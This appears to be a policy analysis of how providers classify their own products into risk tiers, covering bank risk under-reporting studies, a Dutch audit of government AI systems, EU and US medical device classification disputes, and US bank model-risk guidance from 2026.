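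A distrusted firm has to pass an inspection to enter Harrington's trusted group, while a self-classifier enters a low risk tier by declaring that its product is low-risk. An overseer could still use the threat of demotion, for example by making a company that has misclassified one product submit all its classifications for approval for the next five years. A company with many products might fear that more than the fine. But the threat works only if the overseer checks some products in the low tier. If the regulator in Harrington's model never inspected the trusted group, distrusted firms would comply just long enough to join it and then violate the rules forever.

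Economists also dispute whether the model describes real regulators. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result may fail if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as is usual with a new technology. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the high compliance, in which an agency tolerates some violations in return for better behaviour elsewhere.

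### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best measurements of whether institutions understate risk when they assess it themselves come from banking. They cover the risk estimates that determine how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, rather than the tiers into which banks sort their models. But the incentive is similar, because a bank that reports less risk needs less capital.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied value-at-risk, a bank's own estimate of the most it should lose from trading on all but the worst 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds this estimate is called an exception. A bank with an accurate model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its trading is, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher reported estimate. Frequent exceptions therefore suggest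 that the bank's estimate was too low.

The main sample covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This estimate allows for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, such as a market crash. In 2008, the sample banks needed an average of about $1.67 billion in capital for trading risk, so reporting 10% less risk would have cut the average bank's requirement by about $167 million.

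A bank short of capital might also have had a worse model for innocent reasons. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. Regulators place a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year in a green zone, and one with five to nine in a yellow zone, which brings more scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces the added scrutiny and a higher charge, so it risks less by under-reporting. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A difference that large is hard to explain by model quality alone, even though a bank with five exceptions may well have a slightly worse model than one with four.

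The same data suggest that banks do not always understate their trading risk. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so their risk estimates were too high for those calm markets. The average rose to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and fell to 0.15 afterwards. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and under-reporting was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

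Studies of lending also found under-reporting. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual German loans to examine what happened when regulators let banks' own models influence their capital requirements. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more. In their earlier working paper of the same title, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. If a bank predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default, an error of that size would mean that 2.5% to 3% did.

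Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same borrower through a syndicate, a group of banks that share a loan. Differences between the estimates therefore could not come from one bank having safer customers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, especially for large, risky and opaque ones. These banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information about risk.

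These findings make under-classification by self-interested providers more plausible, but they don't show how common it is. A bank can lower its value-at-risk estimate slightly through many small modelling choices, whereas a provider has to place its product on one side of a line and may have to explain why. On the other hand, the bank's estimate can be checked against trading results every day, and there is no comparable check on a claim that a hiring program is low-risk.

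### The Dutch audit of government AI

Direct evidence on tiers is much scarcer. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reviewed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had abandoned. It concluded that the organisations had "an incentive" to classify their systems as low risk.

The full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), infers the incentive from the AI Act's rules. Its summary says the incentive exists because systems outside the high-risk tier don't have to meet the Act's strict requirements. The chapter on classification is more cautious and says only that the lighter duties "possibly" encourage organisations to choose a lower tier. The auditors relied on what the organisations told them and did not check whether any classification was correct, so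 the review can't show that anyone acted on the incentive.

DutchNews (2024) quoted Ewout Irrgang of the audit office as saying there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". In English, "a drive" sounds like a deliberate effort, which the auditors did not establish.

The organisations gave these tiers for the 287 systems that they were using or testing:

| Tier, as the organisation judged it | Systems |
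|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 |
| Limited risk | 60 |
| High risk | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The large number in the lowest tier is not evidence of gaming, because many of the systems did things like transcribing speech or searching internal documents. The organisations also had little to gain from a false answer, because they were filling in a survey and the high-risk duties were still years away.

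The chance of detection was also very low. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a committee of the Dutch lower house asked in writing how the government would prevent departments from classifying systems too low. The state secretary replied that each organisation was responsible for its own classifications, that guides, webinars and a consultation hour were available, and that supervision would follow. But the supervisors could not use their powers until national legislation was in force, and the government did not expect to finish it by August 2025.

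### Other explanations for a low classification

The Dutch review contains better evidence of honest confusion than of gaming. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and one rated its system minimal risk, another limited and the third high. The auditors note that the systems may have had different uses, which would justify different tiers. Another organisation had provisionally rated relatively simple AI as minimal risk and advanced image and text processing as limited risk. It had misunderstood the Act, which classifies systems mainly by their use. It told the auditors that it expected some ratings to change when it did the work properly.

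A provider that misclassifies its product by mistake may also choose to hide the error once it finds out. Suppose it discovers after a year that the product should have been in the high tier. It now faces the same calculation as a provider deciding whether to cheat. If the authority would fine it for reporting the error but is unlikely to find the error on its own, a self-interested provider will keep quiet. Begley and colleagues describe a remedy from work by Kaplow and Shavell, which is to make the penalty for a voluntary report low enough that the offender prefers it to the risk of a heavier one.

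Some companies may instead classify a product too high. Heyes explains that firms may cut pollution below the legal limit because they fear a wrongful penalty, and a cautious provider could put a harmless product in the high tier for the same reason. The Dutch organisations may have done this. One of the systems they rated high-risk detects and responds to threats to digital security, which is not in itself one of the Act's listed uses. But fear of fines is a weak motive if checks are rare. Suppose the provider of a borderline product believes there is a 30% chance that an authority would call it high-risk. With a 10% chance of a check and a €1 million fine, the expected fine for choosing "low" is €30,000, far less than the €200,000 cost of choosing "high".

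Liability and customers can supply one. Let L be the extra damages a provider expects to pay if it under-classifies its product, and B the profit it expects to lose from buyers who insist on the higher standard. Honesty then pays if

$$c \le \pi P + L + B$$

The provider in the earlier example would save €200,000 by under-classifying and has a 10% chance of a €1 million fine. If under-classification also adds a 1% chance of paying €5 million in damages, which makes L €50,000, and costs the provider €60,000 in sales, the right-hand side rises to €210,000. Honest classification is then €10,000 cheaper, even though the authority has done nothing new.

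How much these forces matter depends on the product. If a medical device injures a patient, the patient may well find out and sue. A job applicant whom hiring software wrongly ranks last will probably never know, so L is likely to be small for that software. B can be negative. According to the Dutch auditors, government bodies that adopt a high-risk system must assess its effects on human rights, so a public buyer in a hurry may prefer a product with a low classification. If the provider gained €60,000 from such customers instead of losing it, the right-hand side would be €90,000, and answering "low" would easily be profitable.

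Cason and Gangadharan looked for students who always complied regardless of cost and found none. Every participant broke the rules in at least a third of their decisions. But cheating in a laboratory game harms nobody, and an engineer who believes a product could injure someone may behave very differently.

### Telling gaming from error

Confused and dishonest providers need different remedies. Clearer guidance helps a confused provider, but it may only show a dishonest one which words to use to get a low classification. More checks deter dishonest providers, but confused ones will keep making mistakes until somebody explains the rule.

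A surplus of errors in the low direction doesn't prove gaming, because optimism about one's own product or unfamiliarity with the list of high-risk uses would produce the same pattern. An overseer would learn more from whether errors become more common as the money at stake rises. Among cases of similar difficulty, confusion about the rule should be about as common for providers that would save €20,000 as for those that would save €400,000. The bank studies are persuasive because they make this kind of comparison, either between the same bank with more and less capital or between different banks lending to the same borrower. For AI systems, a researcher could ask assessors with no financial interest to classify the same products from the same descriptions. If the assessors' mistakes went both ways and the providers' went mostly down, the difference would suggest that the incentive played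 a part, although wishful thinking might explain some of it.

A cluster of products just below a threshold is ambiguous evidence of misclassification. If many developers reported training compute slightly under the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, some might be falsifying their records, while others might have responded to the incentive legitimately by training smaller models. Internal records can be clearer evidence. A provider that tells the authority its program only files CVs, but sets its engineers a target for how well the program ranks candidates, can hardly claim to have misunderstood what it does.

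An authority could also run an experiment by randomly assigning low-tier providers to four groups. One would receive a plain explanation of the rule, another a warning that the authority will check a tenth of classifications, a third both, and the last neither. If providers corrected their classifications mainly after the explanation, confusion would be the likelier cause of the errors. If the explanation changed little and the warning changed a lot, that would suggest gaming. However, the warning might also prompt honest but careless providers to read the rule for the first time, so the most informative comparison is between the providers who received only the explanation and those who received both. Both groups would know the rule equally well, so any extra corrections in the second would be due mainly to the threat of a check.

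## Settling disputes over a medical device's class

A medical device's class determines who examines it before it goes on sale. EU law has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). For most class I devices, the maker assesses the device, declares that it meets the law and applies the CE mark itself. From class IIa upwards, the maker also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority to assess devices for a fee. The class has less effect on how safe the device has to be. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health software, notes that the general safety and performance requirements apply to all medical software. A class I maker must meet them too, but no outsider checks this before the device is sold.

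In the United States, most class I devices are exempt from premarket review. Makers of most class II devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and class III devices generally need full approval. The FDA has classified about 1,700 types of device, so a maker mostly has to decide which type its product belongs to. If it picks an exempt type by mistake, it skips premarket review.

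### Why Rule 11 moved software up

Under the EU directive of 1993, makers self-certified much medical software as class I. The directive's rules for powered devices dealt mainly with energy or substances passing between the device and the patient, such as radiation or a drug. Software that only displayed advice transferred neither, so it usually fell under a final rule that put all remaining powered devices in class I. A maker could therefore follow the rules correctly and still put a program that gave dangerous advice in the low tier, which is a rule-level error.

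The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, added a rule for software. Rule 11 works as follows:

- Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to take diagnostic or therapeutic decisions.
- It moves to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
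- Software that monitors physiological processes is in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Specialists still disagree about how much software Rule 11 leaves in class I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says virtually none. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, argues that some software does belong there, and that the rule classes some programs too high and others too low. In its view, harmless decision aids end up in class IIa, while a risky program that neither informs medical decisions nor monitors the body would fall into class I, because the rule is based on the assumption that all critical software does one or the other.

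Official guidance has not settled the matter. The MDCG represents all the member states, but its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) is not legally binding. OpenRegulatory, another consultancy, interprets the guidance to mean that class I software practically doesn't exist, but its undated page *The MDR Class I Software Situation* also lists many such products on the market.

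### A depression app under two readings

Suppose a company sells a 12-week app for adults with depression. Each week the patient answers questions about their mood, and the app shows a score and picks exercises and videos based on the answers. No doctor sees the results. The app is a medical device because its purpose is to relieve a disease, so only its class is in doubt.

The Johner Institute bases its narrow reading on the fact that doctors normally diagnose patients and choose their treatment. As a rule of thumb, software belongs in class I if only patients use it and it does not monitor physiological processes. On this view, someone has already decided to treat the depression with exercises before the patient opens the app, and the app only carries out that treatment. The institute gives software for changing addictive behaviour as an example of this kind. A mood questionnaire arguably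 does not monitor a physiological process either, so the app counts as "all other software" and the company can certify it without outside help.

On the broad reading, it doesn't matter who makes the decision. The score tells the patient whether the treatment is working, and choosing exercises is a therapeutic decision, so the app belongs at least in class IIa. Whether it belongs in a higher class depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. If the app told a severely depressed patient that they were recovering, the patient might put off seeing a doctor and could die. Taken literally, Rule 11 would then put the app in class III, because the class depends on how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. An assessor who also considered likelihood would probably choose class IIa or IIb.

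The narrow reading is hardest to defend for the choice of exercises. The Johner Institute does not apply its rule of thumb to software that hands a doctor's responsibilities to the patient, for example by prescribing medication and its dose. An app that adjusts the treatment to the patient's symptoms is closer to doing this than one that plays the same 12 videos to everyone. The broad reading seems to fit this app better, though a company that wanted class I could greatly strengthen its case by removing the adjustment. OpenRegulatory says that some start-ups cut features to stay in class I.

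Authorities may not agree with each other either. OpenRegulatory reports that one authority considered software for treating depression to be at least class IIa, though it stresses that this is only an anecdote. Yet its list of class I products includes deprexis, an app for patients with depression.

### How many products are in the wrong class

Good counts of wrongly classed class I products are hard to find. OpenRegulatory lists 23 class I programs, including apps for tinnitus, migraine and alcohol addiction. Another program on its list, for patients with dizziness, moved from class I to IIa, but OpenRegulatory doesn't know whether the authority objected to the original class or the maker added features. Even if the authority did object, the list could not be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't show whether anyone examined the other 23 programs.

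Academic work has concentrated on the difficulties manufacturers face. Svempe, in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (2024), reviewed 34 papers and grouped the obstacles they described. The classification problems were uncertainty about whether a product is a medical device, difficulty choosing its class, and the move to higher classes. To estimate how often class I software is misclassified, a researcher would need independent assessors to classify a random sample of it.

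### Industry's case for lower classes

Makers complain mostly about delay and cost. OpenRegulatory estimates that moving from class I to IIa delays a product by at least a year and adds a mid-five-figure sum in audit costs. A start-up with no other product may well lose more from the year without sales than from the audits. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) supports the regulation in general but calls certification, especially of software, overly complex, slow and expensive, and asks for more capacity at the notified bodies.

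The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) accepts much of this. It says that very few notified bodies were available when the rules took effect, which created bottlenecks. Authorities had designated 51 under the device regulation by December 2025, and legislators had extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 to prevent shortages. The Johner Institute adds that over-classification lengthens the wait for all manufacturers, including those whose products really need an assessor.

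The record of complaints comes mostly from industry, however. The European Commission received 427 submissions when it asked for evidence in autumn 2025, including 260 from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organisation. Patients who received bad advice from a class I app would rarely know that its class was the reason nobody had checked it. The benefits of the stricter rules are also uncertain. Svempe found no data showing whether devices had become safer or recalls rarer under the new regulation.

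### The proposed new Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the device regulation, which it estimated would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the changes were targeted simplifications without viable alternatives. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said one objective was to match software classes to clinical risk and avoid moving software into higher classes.

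The new Rule 11 would put medical software in class I by default, with exceptions that depend on whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and on whether the software "drives" or merely "informs" clinical management. Software drives management if its output guides the next diagnostic or treatment step, and informs management if its output will not trigger any action soon.

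Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from this text. Gleiss Lutz expects medical software to be in class I as a general rule, which it calls a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. COCIR agrees with Solicitors Journal because the exceptions that put software in class IIa include software for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation". Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so no software seems to be left for class I.

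The drafters may have had something else in mind. COCIR traces the proposal to an older framework from an international forum of device regulators, which has a third and more significant use of software, to treat or diagnose. The proposal doesn't name that use. If the phrases that mention only a situation were meant to refer to it, the classes would be:

| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
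|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

This version would leave two cases in which a device could be class I and explain why the rule starts with class I. But the words "treat or diagnose" are missing, and when several parts of a classification rule apply to a device, the strictest one counts, so the proposal as written supports COCIR and Solicitors Journal. If depression counts as a serious condition, the depression app would be at least class IIa under either version.

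Repairing the wording would create another problem. Makers describe the intended purpose themselves, and COCIR warns that they could write "informing" where "driving" would be more accurate. Today the choice has little effect because a notified body usually has to check the device either way. If the choice determined whether a program was in class I, two programs with the same functions could get different amounts of checking because their makers described them differently.

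COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. In its main draft, software for non-serious conditions is in class I. Software for serious and critical conditions is in IIa with professional oversight and in IIb or III without it. The depression app has no such oversight, so it would probably be in IIb or III, whereas the narrow reading of the present rule puts it in class I because no doctor is involved. If the company added a therapist to review the scores, the app would drop to IIa.

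COCIR argues that an authority can check for human oversight by asking whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can override it. That is easier to establish than what "inform" means. But the class would still depend on what the maker says will happen in the clinic, and a busy therapist might approve every score without reading it. COCIR takes the idea of human oversight partly from the AI Act, under which oversight does not lower a system's tier.

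Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) points out that a lower device class could also reduce a product's duties under the AI Act. A program that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it could leave the Act's high-risk tier. The Commission's proposal would move the device laws to the part of the Act's Annex I that now contains machinery, leaving most AI requirements to device law.

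The revision is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original proposal. According to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, welcomed parts of it but warned that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Testing companies earn money from such checks, so their association has an interest too. It proposes instead giving cheaper and lighter assessments to makers with a proven record of quality and safety. As with Harrington's trusted group, makers would have to earn the lighter treatment.

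### Who decides when the parties disagree

If a maker and its notified body disagree about a device's class, they refer the question to the national authority in the maker's country, which decides. Authorities can consult each other about doubtful cases through the Helsinki procedure. A member state can also ask the European Commission to settle a device's class for the whole EU, and the Commission can do so on its own initiative.

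The proposed revision would write the Helsinki procedure into law and let authorities ask panels of outside experts for an opinion. The final decision would stay with the national authorities or the Commission. The authority that supervises a notified body would act as an "ombudsperson" in the body's disputes with manufacturers. The Council of the EU reports that governments generally welcome better coordination on classification, but several want a simpler procedure to avoid bottlenecks. Some also doubt that the mechanism for disputes with notified bodies would work as drafted.

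A self-certified product may never reach any of these procedures. Its maker has no notified body to disagree with, so a dispute can begin only if an authority questions the class. Suppose two companies make the same depression app. The first places it in class IIa and applies to a notified body, which might argue for IIb, and the authority would then settle the question. The second places it in class I and starts selling it. Only the more cautious company is sure to have its classification checked. Disputes between makers and notified bodies will therefore mostly concern the boundaries between the higher classes, and an authority will learn little from them about class I.

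OpenRegulatory says that companies find out for certain whether class I was right only when an authority audits them without warning. If the authority disagrees, the company may have to take the product off the market until it has a certificate, so a company with doubts has a strong reason not to ask. A competitor that has paid for a notified body's audit has a reason to complain if it sees a similar app on sale without one, and its complaint may be the authority's first sign of trouble. Injury reports on surgical staplers in the United States and laboratory tests of self-certified COVID kits have also revealed errors in low classes.

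An authority could also look for disputes itself. OpenRegulatory found class I software by filtering Eudamed, the EU's device database, by regulation, class and product type. An authority could do the same and compare each product's stated purpose with Rule 11. This would cost far less than an audit, but the authority would first need to agree with other authorities on how to read the rule. Nine of the 23 programs on OpenRegulatory's list fall under the Hamburg authority. That might mean the authority is lenient, or that several makers of health apps are based there.

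### Three disputes in the United States

In the United States, the FDA both sets device classes and enforces them. A maker unsure of its device's class can ask the agency in writing which class and requirements apply, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't ask and gets the class wrong, the agency has to discover the error some other way.

Theranos promised to run many tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, collected in a small tube called the Nanotainer. The company had identified the tube as a class I device exempt from review. FDA inspectors who visited in August and September 2015 concluded that it was a class II device and that Theranos was shipping it between states without clearance. The FDA published their findings that October, shortly after the *Wall Street Journal* had questioned the company's technology.

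US regulations list blood collection devices as class II, so anyone could have found this item-level error by comparing Theranos's claim about its tube with the rule. Even so, Theranos had been testing paying customers since 2013. The FDA had long chosen not to review most tests that a laboratory develops for its own use, and Theranos relied on that policy. The tube was therefore one of the few parts of its system that clearly needed the agency's review, and the wrong class removed that review too.

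The dispute with WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, came from the company's public marketing. In 2025 it introduced a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure daily, and presented it as a wellness product. US law exempts software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In a warning letter that July, the FDA cited the company's website and rejected the wellness description. It argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a wrong figure could have serious consequences. WHOOP disagreed and kept offering the feature.

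In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position with new guidance on wellness products. A non-invasive wearable can now report blood pressure without FDA review if the maker intends it only for wellness and does not present it as a medical-grade device or as a way to diagnose or manage a disease. A feature like WHOOP's could qualify, depending on how the company describes it. The danger of a misleading estimate had not changed in the six months before the guidance. If the FDA was right about that danger in 2025, it has now put a whole type of product in too low a tier. But if the danger is small, the FDA was trying to put WHOOP's feature in too high a tier when it sent the warning letter. Evidence on what people do after a wrong reading, such as whether they skip medication or delay seeing a doctor, would help settle how large the danger is.

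The FDA also revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Since 2016, US law has exempted some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice and the program does not analyse medical images or signals. In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly, saying that a program did not qualify if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The dispute came to light because software companies that faced review under the 2022 guidance objected openly, and an industry coalition petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw it. Companies whose products were already exempt had no reason to ask the agency to reconsider.

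## Deciding what a low-tier bank model must still undergo

A bank builds or buys its models, decides how much each one matters, and checks whether they work. Different teams usually do these jobs, and government examiners later look at a selection of the models. A low-tier model therefore gets little scrutiny beyond what the bank chooses to maintain.

A bank model turns data into an estimate that people use to make a decision. Suppose a bank lends money for home improvements. Its model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default, and the bank sets the interest rate accordingly. If the model estimates a 2% chance when the true chance is 4%, the bank charges too little interest.

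Validation is the bank's test of whether a model is reliable and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides it into three components. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, data and assumptions. They might object that the loan model's developers used data only from years of low unemployment. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with events. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 310 borrowers defaulted, they would want to know why. Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons as customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve also wants "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed.

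### A scorecard for materiality

How much of this work a model gets depends largely on its materiality, which the Federal Reserve bases on exposure and purpose. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the portfolio affected, but it has to judge purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.

The guidance contains no formula, so each bank needs its own method. A simple scorecard might look like this:

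| Points | Exposure (loans affected) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $500 million | Internal reports |
| 2 | $500 million to $2 billion | Planning or marketing |
| 3 | $2 billion to $10 billion | Pricing or lending decisions |
| 4 | Over $10 billion | Accounts, capital or regulatory requirements |

The bank adds the two scores. A total of 2 to 4 puts the model in the low tier, 5 or 6 in the medium tier, and 7 or 8 in the high tier.

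Customers have borrowed $450 million in home-improvement loans and can draw another $150 million under agreed limits. If the bank counts both amounts, the model scores 2 for exposure and 3 for purpose, and the total of 5 puts it in the medium tier. Counting only the money already lent lowers the exposure score to 1 and the total to 4, which puts the model in the low tier. Both ways of measuring the portfolio are defensible, so the same model could end up in either tier.

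Adding the scores also lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on the other. A model that produces figures for the bank's accounts but covers only $300 million of loans scores 5 and lands in the medium tier. That fits poorly with the guidance, which says either exposure *or* purpose can give a model higher materiality. A bank could instead use the higher of the two scores, with 4 meaning high tier, 3 medium and anything below 3 low. The home-improvement model would then be in the medium tier however the bank measured the portfolio. But the number of score combinations that put a model in the high tier would rise from 3 to 7 out of 16, so the validators would probably have more work.

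Neither version of the scorecard counts complexity. The Federal Reserve treats complexity, assumptions and data quality as a model's inherent risk, which affects its overall risk but not its materiality. A bank can therefore call a very complex model immaterial if little depends on it.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to review every model, even an unimportant one, at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended and whether earlier validation was still sufficient. The review could be brief and simply confirm the earlier work.

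On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which does not include a yearly review. A bank may need only to identify an immaterial model and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

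Performance monitoring can show that a model is inaccurate, but not that its tier is wrong. A model that predicts defaults perfectly may have become vital to the bank since it was last scored, and an inaccurate model may still be trivial. Only monitoring the conditions checks the tier directly, and SR 26-2 lets the bank decide what those conditions are and how often to check them.

The 2026 definition of a model is also narrower than the 2011 one. *Despite FHFA's Recognition of Significant Risks* (2020), from the FHFA Office of Inspector General, quotes a definition based on the 2011 guidance that covers quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. (FHFA is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.) The 2026 definition drops "mathematical" and requires the method to be "complex". It excludes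 simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

A spreadsheet that multiplies $3 billion of loans by a fixed loss rate of 2% gives expected losses of $60 million. If the right rate is 3%, that figure is $30 million too low. A spreadsheet that supplies this figure to the accounts would score 7 on the scorecard, but the bank may never score it because it is simple arithmetic. The bank would have to ask where the 2% came from. It could itself be the product of a model if an analyst estimated it from past defaults, but the guidance may not apply if a manager chose it years ago.

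The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities, but smaller banks would normally rely on their own risk management.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank has ignored an "immaterial" model for five years therefore has to show that the neglect was unsafe, which will probably require showing that the model matters, as the bank has denied. The change comes amid a wider dispute over examiners' powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee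 has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

### The missing request for information on AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other AI models. The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect each bank's governance to determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must sort out many of their concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

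In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's list of announcements, *2026 Bulletins* (2026), contains no such request up to 2 December, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then.

In June, examiners began asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general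 want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance.

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI and does not imply superhuman abilities. The OCC suggests classifying AI by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making it is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated it is. The agency points out that a simple rule-based agent authorised to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

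This approach fits poorly with the OCC's own April guidance, which applies only to certain types of technology. A program that moves money according to fixed rules is probably not a "model" under SR 26-2, yet an examiner using the November framework could treat it as one of the bank's riskiest systems. The framework should therefore cover some dangerous tools that the April definition misses. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks.

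### When a correct tier goes out of date

A bank can score a model correctly and still have it in the wrong tier a year later. Suppose the bank counts only money already lent, so the home-improvement model starts in the low tier with $450 million of loans. If the portfolio grows by 5% a quarter, it reaches about $521 million after nine months, and the model should then be in the medium tier. The bank would notice three months later if it rescored its models every year, but it would take more than two years to notice if it rescored them every three years.

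Reuse can change a model's tier even when the model and the portfolio stay the same. If the finance department starts using the same model to estimate loan losses for the bank's accounts, the purpose score rises from 3 to 4 and the total from 4 to 5. The model may also be a poor fit for the new use. A model that ranks applicants well enough for pricing can still be wrong about the total number of defaults, the figure needed for the accounts. The Federal Reserve considers further analysis sound practice before a model is extended to a new use, but the finance department may not realise that this applies when it copies a number from a colleague's report.

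To catch such changes, a bank could set triggers that make it score a model again:

| Change | Possible trigger | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Loans reach 80% of the next exposure band | Finance staff, from monthly balances |
| New use | Another team or system starts receiving the output | IT staff who approve the connection, or the new user |
| More important purpose | The output enters the accounts or a regulatory report | Staff who prepare the document |
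| Less human control | Employees stop reviewing the output before acting on it | The manager of the business unit |
| Worse performance | Errors exceed a set limit for two quarters in a row | Whoever monitors the model |
| New version from a supplier | The supplier changes its method or data | Staff who manage the contract |
| Unfamiliar economic conditions | Unemployment or interest rates leave the range in the model's original data | The bank's economists |

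The growth trigger would have flagged the home-improvement model on the day the bank classified it, because $450 million is 90% of the way to the next band. Worse performance is a weaker signal because it may only mean that the model needs repair, but it gives the bank a reason to check what depends on the model.

Few of the people in the last column know which tier a model is in, and most have no reason to contact the validators. The model's owner is better placed to combine what they notice but may not want the extra work of a higher tier. The studies of trading and lending found that banks that gain from low risk estimates tend to produce them, and an owner with a deadline has a similar temptation. It would be safer to send the signals from finance and IT directly to the team responsible for model risk. Even then, nobody in IT will see an employee paste a model's output into a spreadsheet.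 Asking each department every year which estimates it relies on would catch some of those cases.

For AI tools, Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework provides for an assessment before deployment and again after a material change. Gradual growth is easy to miss under such a rule because no single month brings a material change. Frequent revisions are also a problem if a bank reassesses a model's tier only after unusually large changes, because several small revisions could together produce a very different model without triggering a reassessment. The FHFA Office of Inspector General found that one of Fannie Mae's high-risk models had changed version in each of six consecutive years.

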